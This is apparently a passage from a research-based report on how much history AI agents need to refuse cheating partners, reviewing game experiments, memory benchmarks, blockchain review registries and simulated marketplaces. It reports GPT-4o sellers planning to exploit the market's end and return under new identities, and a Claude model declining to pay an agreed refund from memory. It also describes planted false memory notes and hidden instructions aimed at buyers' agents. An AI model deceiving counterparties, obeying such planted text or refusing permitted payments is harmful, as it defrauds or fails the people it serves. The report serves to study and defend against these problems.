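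A buyer that refuses every agent built on one model would be making a similar choice. This comparison is an inference, since Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did not study markets, and they used a game called Stag Hunt, in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. But the buyer's position is much the same if it can see which model a seller uses but can't otherwise tell sellers apart. Suppose 10 percent of sellers using one model are cheats, compared with 5 percent for another. A buyer with plenty of sellers to choose from would do best to avoid the first model, even though 90 percent of the sellers using it are honest.

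Model names may be an even worse guide than colours were. The agents in the boat races couldn't change colour, but a cheat can switch to a model with a better reputation, while honest sellers may stay with the one they know. Verified identifiers would be a better guide, but buyers would have to use them. The learners in the boat races relied too much on colour even though they could see every badge.

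## What happens when language-model agents see more history?

Language-model agents often cooperate less when they see more past rounds, at least if they have to stay with the same partner. In the main experiment on this question, cooperation fell in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. But in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated, regardless of how long the record was. The agents had no way to refuse a partner, so the results show how memory affects reciprocity but don't show how well it helps an agent exclude defectors.

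### Up to 80 visible rounds

In these experiments, a language model's only information about earlier rounds is what its prompt contains, so researchers can set its memory depth exactly by choosing how many past rounds to include (the history length).

In *The Memory Curse*, two or three copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds, with history lengths from 0 to 80. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own long-term score and said there was a 99 percent chance of another round. Each agent wrote out its reasoning before it moved. The researchers ran every combination of model, game and history length three times.

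The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Only a price of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

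The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 300, 200, 100 and 0. Under the conditions given earlier, grim trigger needs a continuation probability of only 0.5, and one round of memory is enough to deter cheating. Even agents with a history length of one therefore had the information and incentive they needed to cooperate.

These are the percentages of cooperative moves with two visible rounds and with 80:

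| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
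| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

With no history, six of the seven models cooperated in 3 to 54 percent of moves in the prisoner's dilemma. With one visible round, all seven cooperated in at least 99 percent of moves, and five stayed at or above that level with every longer history. GPT-OSS-20B was the main exception. Its cooperation rate fell from 92.1 percent with two visible rounds to 36 percent with five and 12 percent with 40, then rose to 20.6 percent with 80.

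In 15 of the 18 settings where cooperation declined, it fell by more than 20 percentage points between history lengths of 2 and 80, but Mistral-7B's fell by only 3 points in the trust game. The researchers call the other ten settings immune because they report cooperation of at least 95 percent throughout, which is only roughly true. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90 percent in the trust game with ten rounds visible, and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated in just 0.4 percent of moves in the traveler's dilemma with one round visible.

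Cooperation rates can also make the traveler's dilemma results look worse than they are. With one visible round, the Llama-4-Scout-17B agents settled on a price of 4 and earned 4 points each, although that price did not count as cooperation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation fell from 89 to 8 percent, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 points to 3.97. Two players who always name the lowest price get 2 points each, so Qwen's agents still achieved about two thirds of the possible gain above that level.

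Three runs per setting is a small sample for results this unstable. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, one set of three runs with GPT-OSS-20B averaged 5 percent cooperation and another averaged 21 percent.

All seven models have openly available weights, and all are small or old by current standards. Mistral-7B has only about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Size alone doesn't explain the declines, because GPT-OSS-120B, which has the most parameters, fell from at least 75 percent to at most 13 percent in three of the four games.

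### Why a long record can keep a feud going

Suppose two cooperative agents each defect by accident in 1 percent of rounds. An agent's prompt then contains no defections 96 percent of the time with a history length of two, but only 20 percent of the time with a history length of 80. If either agent retaliates, further defections enter the record and give both agents more reason to defect.

The researchers explain the declines in much the same way, and some of the agents' written reasoning fits that explanation. Gemma-3-12B tried cooperating to break a run of defections when it saw two rounds of the trust game, but when it saw 80, it decided to keep copying its partner because the partner had defected so consistently. The partner was another instance of Gemma-3-12B and may have reasoned the same way.

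GPT-OSS-20B got stuck differently in the public goods game. With 20 visible rounds, one agent decided to contribute only after both others had contributed in the same round. If three copies of a model all follow that rule, none ever starts contributing. Ma and colleagues found that students who saw several past rounds could also get stuck.

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the models almost never defected once they could see any history. The 80 rounds in their prompts were therefore almost entirely cooperative, so these results can't show how the models would treat a partner that had defected against them.

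The experiment also left out the main reason for keeping records, which is to detect committed defectors. Çetin and Bingol's model includes such defectors, but in this experiment every agent played against copies of itself, so there were none to detect. A longer memory could do little except keep a record of old defections between agents that would all have gained by cooperating.

### Is it the length of the record or its contents?

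A long prompt might confuse a model whatever it contains. To test this, the researchers kept the history length at 80 in the trust game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. These are the percentages of cooperative moves:

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 60 invented, 20 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 10 | 25 | 84 |
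| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 7 | 54 | 97 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45 | 2 | 46 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 30 | 45 |

All five models cooperated more when shown 78 invented rounds than when shown 80 real ones, although both histories were equally long. Prompt length therefore can't explain the whole decline in cooperation.

But all five also cooperated more than they did with only two real rounds. Besides removing unfavorable evidence, the invented rounds gave each agent false evidence that its partner was reliable. A long history with neutral contents would have better tested whether length itself has any effect.

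This result is worrying for an agent that needs protection. If a dishonest toner seller could insert 78 invented deliveries into a buyer's notes, the buyer would probably trust the seller more.

In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers compared invented histories of pure cooperation with histories that mixed full cooperation and full defection in proportions based on real play. When each history ended with two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 42 percent of moves after the cooperative history and 3 percent after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's figures were 52 and 29 percent, so both models responded to recorded defections.

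Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated almost every time with either kind of history. These models had hardly ever defected in this game, so their mixed histories probably contained few defections, and the result is only weak evidence that they keep cooperating after seeing defections.

### When one agent remembers more than another

The researchers also paired agents with a history length of 2 with agents with a history length of 80. In the trust game, the short-history agents cooperated more than their partners in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the short-history agents cooperated in 32 percent of moves and the long-history agents in 4 percent.

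However, player 1 always had the short history in the reported pairs, and the two players face different incentives. The partner, who decides whether to share, earns more by keeping the money whatever the investor does. The investor does better by investing if it expects the partner to share. Part of the difference may therefore come from the players' roles.

The public goods game is a fairer test because all three players have the same choices. When one agent saw two rounds and the other two saw 80, these were their rates of contribution:

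| Model | Agent that saw 2 rounds | Agents that saw 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64% | 59% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 91% | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |

Memory length made a large difference for only two of the five models. Its effect on whole groups also varied by model. With GPT-OSS-20B, contributions fell from 47 percent when all three agents had short histories to 28 percent when one had a long history and 16 percent when two did. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, they rose from 83 percent to 89 and then 90 percent across the same conditions.

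The researchers call the agents with long histories "grudge-holders" and treat the short memory as a useful form of forgiveness. But the GPT-OSS-20B agent with the short history earned about 0.33 points per round less than each of its partners, because a player that contributes always ends the round with 1 point less than one that doesn't. That is a large loss in a game where full cooperation gains each player only 0.5 points. A toner buyer in this position would keep paying a seller that rarely delivered.

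### Does written reasoning make it worse?

In another version of the experiment, the agents wrote only their move, without any reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 settings, lower in 4 and the same in 7. The largest difference was for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, which cooperated in every move without written reasoning and in 7 percent of moves with it.

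Some of this cooperation had little to do with the partner's behaviour. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma and almost never did in the other two games. It did so at nearly every history length, including zero, so it apparently defaulted to one move in each game. Two agents that always cooperate get perfect results together, but a defector could exploit either one indefinitely.

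The exception was a history length of three, at which Gemma-3-12B jumped to contributing in 79 percent of moves in the public goods game. Several other models' results also jumped at this length, to levels close to those with written reasoning. The prompts or the data may contain a mistake.

Written reasoning can't be the only cause of the declines. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 97 to 25 percent in the prisoner's dilemma as its history length rose from 2 to 80, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91 to 2 percent in the trust game.

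### Training a model to look ahead

The researchers suspected that agents stopped cooperating because a long record drew their attention away from the future. They counted forward-looking terms and terms about risk, betrayal and past patterns in 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 percent of the total in the ten immune settings and 34 percent in the other 18.

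This is weak evidence about causes. The forward-looking list includes phrases such as "mutual benefit" and words for continuing to cooperate, which agents naturally use when already cooperating. Agents in a run of defections have more reason to write about betrayal.

A training experiment offers better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 selected examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to 100 percent. In games not used for training, it rose from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game.

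The training clearly changed more than the model's play in a single game, but it may not have taught the model to reason about the future. Of the reasoning that passed the selection, 98 percent ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to look for the cooperative move. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that the move had a different label in the traveler's dilemma. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to train another copy of the model on cooperative decisions with a different style of reasoning.

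The trained model also faced only copies of itself in testing. In three of the games, it cooperated in at least 92 percent of moves at every history length from 2 to 80. Cooperating this often is ideal with an honest partner, but it would be a serious weakness if the model did the same with a partner whose record was full of fraud.

### Fixed partners, new partners and visible records

More recent models don't cooperate by default, but they often cooperate with a fixed partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents in the same four games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with written reasoning and one without. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

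Unlike the agents in *The Memory Curse*, these agents played different models as well as copies of themselves. They saw three past rounds and knew there was an 80 percent chance of another round. In some conditions they kept the same partners, while in others they got random new partners every round and could read about those partners' past.

The researchers scored each group from 0, if everyone defected, to 100 percent, if everyone cooperated. These are the shares of the possible gain that the agents achieved, calculated from the average payoffs:

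| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no history | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Fixed partners | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| New partners, with their recent rounds | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| New partners, with their recent rounds and those of their earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |

The scores for the trust game may be too generous. If the investor entrusts the money, the two players earn 20 points between them whether the partner shares it or keeps it all, so the average payoff is the same for honest trade and steady exploitation.

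Adding information about earlier partners seemed to make things worse here, although in theory it should help, as second-order records do. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't use the extra information well, or that the wording of the record caused the problem.

The models also responded poorly to good records. They punished bad behaviour, defecting in 80 to 100 percent of cases against new partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet. A shared record can't encourage honesty if agents treat partners with a good record worse than partners with no record.

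The weaker models caused part of the problem. In a further calculation, higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones, and the share of the possible gain achieved with fixed partners rose from 59 to 99 percent.

From the start, two arrangements that need no history did better than fixed partners. Agents achieved 70 percent of the possible gain when they could hand their decisions to a mediator that followed a published rule, and 80 percent when they could agree on payments that depended on each player's move.

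Tewolde and colleagues also changed the number of visible rounds, but only in the prisoner's dilemma and only from two to four. These are the shares of the possible gain:

| Visible rounds | Fixed partners | New partners, with their recent rounds | New partners, with earlier partners' rounds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 85% | 42% | 41% |

Showing agents two rounds of history worked best with new partners, but showing four worked slightly better than three. With fixed partners, two and four worked equally well. Performance did not decline steadily as agents saw more history, and the range tested is too narrow to show how 80 rounds would affect these models.

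With new partners and the simpler record, the agents achieved 54 percent of the possible gain when the continuation probability was 0.7, but only 32 percent when it was 0.9. Theory predicts the opposite, since a good reputation is worth more when the game is likely to last. The models may therefore have been responding to something other than the incentives, such as how the prompt described them.

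### How much depends on the wording?

Small changes in a prompt can matter more than the differences between most of these conditions. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The prompt described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a list or a table, without changing its meaning.

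GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats. Each rate came from 30 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. *CoopEval* also tested GPT-5.2, and the model's results there could be equally sensitive to prompt layout.

Ye and colleagues also chose to test the format of an agent's memory, because researchers describe it inconsistently and rarely check its effect. The 76-point difference came from the description of the agent, not from its memory, so it doesn't measure the effect of memory format. But it is a reason to be cautious about treating a history length of 80 as a single condition.

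*The Memory Curse* listed every visible round separately, with each player's move and the resulting payoff. A toner buyer could keep 80 such lines about a seller, or a note that the seller had delivered 76 of 80 orders and last failed 31 orders ago. The note contains most of the evidence useful for deciding whether to order again. But a model might react differently to four failures spread through a long list than to one sentence showing how small a share of the orders they were. The researchers propose future work on summaries and selective forgetting.

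### Reciprocity is not exclusion

Neither *The Memory Curse* nor *CoopEval* let agents refuse or leave a partner. The researchers assigned every partner, and an agent that distrusted its partner could protect itself only by defecting. That defection went into the record and gave the partner a reason to defect too. A buyer that can decline an order can protect itself without defecting, so a long memory need not lead to mutual retaliation.

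A long memory could also do more harm when buyers can refuse to trade, because a buyer that refuses an honest seller by mistake may never discover the error, while two agents that keep defecting may still return to cooperation. The decline in *The Memory Curse* therefore doesn't show whether a buyer that sees 80 orders would exclude defectors better or worse than one that sees two.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of gossip, comes closer to examining exclusion. Language-model agents played a donation game in which no pair met more than once and only one agent in each meeting, the donor, could help the other. The recipient then posted a public message about what had happened, in one of five tones expressing approval or disapproval. Later donors could read all the messages and combine them with their own experience.

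Agents in this game never meet the same partner twice, so private memory can't help them recognise one. If nobody shares information, selfish agents have no reason to help, but GPT-4o Mini still helped in 36 percent of meetings without gossip and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Public messages make cooperation possible if agents care enough about future rounds, and the minimum level of care is the same as for two players who play each other repeatedly.

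Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and found that gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents gradually identified persistent defectors and stopped helping them. They could also compare messages with their own experience, which limited the damage from false reports. Simple good-or-bad labels did not fully replace the written messages. One likely reason is that a message can include an agent's reason for withholding help, which is missing from a bare record of defections.

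In a donation game, withholding help has the same effect as refusing to deal, because neither side gains or loses anything. The defectors in this study therefore faced a form of exclusion, although the researchers kept matching them with new partners. The agents used a shared record to exclude them, so the result doesn't show how much an agent must remember for itself.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* suggests that agents that can choose their partners won't necessarily use what they know, because its buyers were driven by price.

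## Do the thresholds carry over to deployed AI agents?

The slot counts in the threshold models hardly limit deployed agents, because an ordinary database can hold a record of every partner. The models' requirement for how often an agent must recognise and refuse a defector still applies. An agent with unlimited storage can still fail to meet it if the agent doesn't act on its records or if the defector has returned under a new name. Better software can make an agent check its records before every payment, but it can't match those records to a name nobody has seen before.

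### What agents keep about their partners

A language model works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Within a session, developers typically give an agent its history by adding past messages to the prompt or summarising them, as *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) describes. Anything that should outlast the session needs separate storage. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) distinguishes systems that compress the past into the context window, systems that let the agent write and look up its own notes, and systems that search an outside store on demand. The firms that operate agents usually also have logs of payments and messages, which the agent may not be able to read.

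Suppose the toner buyer pays a seller in March and gets nothing. During that session, the agent can read the whole exchange. Once the context window fills up, a summary may mention that an order failed but leave out the seller's name, so the agent can't use it to refuse that seller. A note in external storage could last for years, but it helps only if the agent looks it up before ordering again. The operator's payment log has all the details, but the agent can't use them unless somebody has given it access to the log.

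### Is there room for every partner?

If an agent keeps 25 tokens on each partner, records of 5,000 sellers take 125,000 tokens, and a list of 100 known defectors takes 2,500. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English on average, so 25 tokens can hold an account name, two counts and a date.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave one of the smaller models it tested a context window of 131,072 tokens. The 5,000 records would fill 95 percent of that window, and the list of defectors would fill 2 percent. In a database, the records would take up about half a megabyte and the list about 10 kilobytes.

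The thresholds require even less memory. With 100 defectors among 5,000 players, the same estimate gives about 2,000 partners (50,000 tokens) that cooperators would need to remember if they forget at random. Cooperators that remember only defectors would need about 40 entries (1,000 tokens).

Reading the records can cost more than storing them. A buyer that read all 5,000 records before each of its 2,000 annual orders would process 250 million tokens a year. If software retrieved only the record of the seller in question, the buyer would process 50,000. It would also avoid the long prompts full of old defections that made some models less cooperative in *The Memory Curse*.

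### Do agents use what they have stored?

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether agents act on stored facts. Their agents worked through short series of sessions in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In one session an agent learned a fact, such as the refund a customer had agreed to. In a later session it needed that fact and could get it only from memory. In the hardest series the fact changed in between, and only the latest version was correct. These are the shares of the hardest tasks that agents completed:

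| Type of memory | Three older models, all kinds of work | Claude Sonnet 5, customer support only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5% | 0% |
| Full transcript of earlier sessions | 100% | 100% |
| Search for the most similar passages | 30–95% | 75% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% | 100% |
| Table of facts that new values overwrite | 70–100% | 100% |

Search was the least reliable method, partly because of how agents used the results. In 55 of these tasks, the search gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. (The true number may be slightly higher, because the scoring sometimes missed a fact that the agent had reformatted.) The search often returned the old value too, with nothing to show which was newer. A toner buyer could have the same problem if its notes on a seller were positive in January but recorded cheating in April. Software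 can avoid the conflict by keeping one row per seller and updating it after every order.

Summaries worked well only when a model rewrote them. When Mishra and Mishra shortened the history just by cutting text, GPT-4.1 mini completed at most 15 percent of the hardest tasks. But each series contained only a few facts to remember, whereas a short summary of dealings with 5,000 sellers would have to leave out most of the sellers.

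How well a table of facts works also depends on how the facts are extracted. In IT operations, success on tasks that needed several facts fell from 100 to 40 percent when a model extracted the facts rather than hand-written rules doing so. A buyer can avoid relying on a model for this by taking its data directly from payment and delivery systems. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) also tests whether agents can act on what they remember. It has 400 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that 91 percent of them can't be solved without long-term memory.

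Agents have to remember more players if they don't act on every relevant record. In the market of 100 players with 10 defectors, cooperators that forget at random have to recognise about 41 percent of the defectors they meet. If they acted on only 30 out of every 55 relevant records, they would need to remember about 75 players instead of 41, or seven or eight defectors instead of four or five. With 90 defectors, they would need to recognise 64 percent, which is impossible however much they remember, because they would act on only about 55 percent of their records. These figures are only illustrative, since Mishra and Mishra did not test blocklists. An operator can also avoid the problem with a simple program that blocks payments to anyone on the blocklist, whatever the model outputs.

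Even an agent that reads its records may draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, four GPT-5.1 buyers could choose among four GPT-5.1 sellers in each of 16 rounds, and every buyer saw its own past purchases. One version of the experiment kept the sellers' labels fixed so that buyers could recognise each seller, while another changed the labels every round.

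When the sellers were instructed to maximise their own profit, the buyers earned less in total with fixed labels ($55) than with changing ones ($160), and less than the $102 they would have earned by never buying. The buyers in the fixed-label market had stable names and complete histories, yet they kept returning to sellers that cheated them. When the sellers had no particular goal, recognition helped, and the buyers earned $184 with fixed labels and $103 with changing ones.

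### Which assumptions hold in agent markets?

Çetin and Bingol's model makes six assumptions that matter here:

| Assumption | How agent markets differ | Effect on the history an agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identities are stable | An owner can start a new copy or open a new account | No blocklist is long enough against a defector that keeps changing names, but a list of good partners still works |
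| Every defection is visible | A missing delivery is obvious, but an inflated bill may not be | Rises, because some defections leave no trace |
| Players meet at random | Agents can search, compare and return to sellers they know | Falls for agents that return to a few sellers |
| Players never change type | Owners change models and instructions, and a seller may behave well until a large order arrives | More recent rounds with each partner, while old ones lose value |
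| Refusing is free, and so is being cheated | A refused order can often go to another seller, but a cheated buyer loses money | Falls if replacements are easy to find, rises with the loss from each fraud |
| Memory is scarce | A database can hold every partner | No longer limits most agents |

The market with GPT-5.1 buyers shows why it matters whether buyers can see that they were cheated. A seller could give the cheap treatment on every visit and charge for the expensive one. The cheap treatment solved the buyer's problem half the time, and the buyer then couldn't tell that it had overpaid, so a seller that always cheated had a one-in-eight chance of getting through three visits without arousing suspicion. More records of the same kind would help only slowly, whereas an itemised bill that the buyer could check would reveal overcharging immediately.

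The same formula gives an estimate of the effect of refusal. Suppose 50 of 100 players defect, and cooperators that refuse a defector can trade with one another instead. Under random forgetting, the threshold falls from 46 slots to about 31. If the victim also loses 1 point in each fraud, the threshold is about 38.

It is harder to establish how often the same partners meet. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million automated payments over 30 days on Base, a blockchain where software can pay for data and other services. There were 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, so the average buyer made 689 payments, each worth about 5 cents. If buyers had chosen sellers at random, only about three of those payments would have gone to a seller the buyer had already paid. Jin and colleagues instead describe a market of repeated small purchases. A buyer's own history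 would be much more useful there than under random choice, but these totals don't show how often the same pair met.

### What public registries record

Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find and message each other, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these protocols, the main ones for connecting agents, leave questions of trust to the applications that use them.

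The ERC-8004 standard is meant to fill this gap with public registries on blockchains. One registry gives each agent an identity, another collects reviews, and a third is for independent checks of agents' work. *Tempting the Agent* dates the proposal to August 2025, three months after the launch of x402, the payment protocol that Jin and colleagues studied.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found no working registry for independent checks. These are their main results for the other two:

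| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
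| Typical cost of lifting a score above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can review the agent without having dealt with it, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts first received money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people may use the same exchange, but many of the largest groups also gave similar scores with identical labels.

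The registry's built-in summary makes manipulation easier because it takes a plain average and puts almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting how much any one funder's accounts can affect a score.

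A toner buyer could consider only reviews with proof of payment, but few would remain. On Base, at most 0.6 percent of reviews, or about 740, had such proof. Even if each of these reviews was for a different agent, only one in 39 rated agents would have one.

Owners can transfer the identities, so a defector could take over an agent with a good record and use it to cheat. A buyer should record who owned the agent at the time of each order and treat it as a stranger if the owner changes.

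Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 reviews on 26 networks as of 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62 percent of the identities but only 2 percent of the reviews, or about one review for every 20 identities. Their counts for Ethereum and Base are lower than those from May, so the two studies probably counted differently, and comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

Neither set of figures measures how many buyers lost money or how many defectors were excluded. Xiong and colleagues documented manipulated scores but did not study whether the manipulation led to losses. For now, an agent can't safely replace its own memory with these reviews.

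### Cheating in simulated marketplaces

Experiments show more clearly how agents behave, though most used older models. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents for up to 100 customers look for restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. They can't leave ratings or ask for refunds unless researchers add those actions.

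Each customer in the experiments had a single request, so the results can't show whether agents exclude sellers that have cheated them before, but they do show that agents may choose carelessly. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as good quality. Agents also made worse decisions when they had more choice. When the first search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

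An agent that takes the first offer gives an advantage to defectors that make offers quickly, however good the agent's memory is. The buyer's software should therefore remove known defectors from the search results before the model sees them.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-4o sellers in a market with repeated trade and visible ratings. Sellers could sell low-quality goods as high-quality ones, and buyers found out only after paying. When asked, all sellers described plans to exploit the end of the market, and 63 percent considered returning under a new identity. The threshold model assumes fixed types, so it doesn't fit sellers who may plan to cooperate at first and defect later.

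In another version of the market, sellers could also put down a deposit as a guarantee. A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from a false one, but lost an $8 deposit if the buyer proved the fraud. Cheating under a guarantee therefore stops paying once buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of false sales. These are the averages from five runs of each version:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
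|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| False sales | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Buyers' total benefit | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |

Deposits were less effective in a simulated price war, where sellers made about eight false sales per run with deposits and ten without. *Tempting the Agent* describes ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 that instead holds the buyer's payment until an evaluator decides whether the seller has done the job. A buyer using it would mainly have to remember which evaluators were honest, and there may be far fewer evaluators than sellers.

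### When a counterparty can change the memory

An agent that writes its own notes bases them partly on what the other side tells it. A dishonest seller could try to plant a false note, perhaps by stating on an invoice that a missing order had arrived. A rival could plant false complaints about an honest seller. The damage can outlast the conversation, because the agent may read the false note before every later order. Bansal and colleagues included related tactics in their experiments, such as fake awards, invented reviews and instructions to buyers' agents hidden in a business description.

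Mishra and Mishra tested memories that contained outdated records, a milder problem than deliberate lies. When they added such records at a rate of 30 percent, agents that combined search with a table of facts completed 25 percentage points fewer tasks. Agents with a table that a model had filled in completed about 20 points fewer, though that result could be due to chance. Agents with a table that used fixed rules lost no more than 5 points, because the rules rejected records that the model accepted.

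Claude Opus 4.8 was less likely to act on its own memory than the other models were. In a small test, it correctly recalled the latest refund amount but sometimes declined to pay it. The reason it gave was that the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages, which repeated what the customer had claimed. Even with a full transcript, it completed only 75 percent of the tasks, while the other models completed all of them. Such caution could protect a buyer from planted notes, but it would also delay honest trades.

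A safer design keeps the seller's messages out of the records used to decide whether to buy. Software can count orders and failures from the buyer's own payment and delivery data, and the model can read the seller's messages but not change those counts. If the operator also keeps a log that the agent can't edit, the operator can later find a false entry and restore the correct one.

### How long can an agent keep a record?

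Privacy law may require an agent's operator to delete records that the agent could still use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation broadly allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose. People can also ask organisations to delete data about them, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. The regulation protects people rather than companies, so it mostly doesn't cover a limited company's delivery record, but it does cover a sole trader's. It generally exempts individuals who keep notes for purely personal purposes.

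A time limit on keeping records matters most to buyers that order rarely. Identifying a seller that cheats in 30 percent of orders takes about 16 orders, which would take a monthly buyer 16 months and a buyer that orders twice a year eight years. If both had to delete their records after a year, the monthly buyer would have 12 orders to judge by and the other would have two.

But deletion doesn't necessarily make cheating profitable. Suppose a seller cheats a buyer, waits until the buyer deletes the record, and cheats it again. With the usual points, the seller gets 5 points each time it cheats, while an honest seller gets 3 for every order. The honest seller earns more points as long as the buyer would have ordered at least twice in each deletion period.

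Public blockchains raise the opposite problem because their records are permanent. When a reviewer withdraws an ERC-8004 review, the registry marks it as withdrawn but never deletes it. Anyone can then audit the history, but keeping the review may conflict with a deletion request if the agent belongs to an identifiable person. Permanent records can also shut out sellers that have improved, as in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model.

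### A minimal record

An agent doesn't need a transcript of every deal to refuse defectors. For a toner buyer, one row per seller with these fields would be enough to apply most of the rules described so far:

| Field | Example | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account, company, payment address, host and model version | A new account is cheap, and failures that share an owner or model version show whom to avoid |
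| Totals | 41 orders, 3 unprovoked failures | Two counts can separate accidents from cheating if the seller's behaviour is steady |
| Latest outcomes | The last 16 orders, in order | A good seller can turn bad, and old successes would hide the change |
| The buyer's own conduct | Paid every time | A seller that didn't deliver may have been retaliating |
| Trust so far | Largest order delivered: $200 | Small first orders make it less profitable to cheat and move on |
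| Source | Own delivery data, or a named buyer's report | Other buyers can lie, and sellers can plant false notes |
| Status and review date | Refused, trial order possible in June | Permanent refusal loses honest sellers, and the law may require deletion |

The identity field needs the most care. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that, beyond a name or payment address, an agent's identity should link it to its operator, its software version, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour. A buyer often won't know all of this, but even a payment address can connect two accounts that look unrelated.

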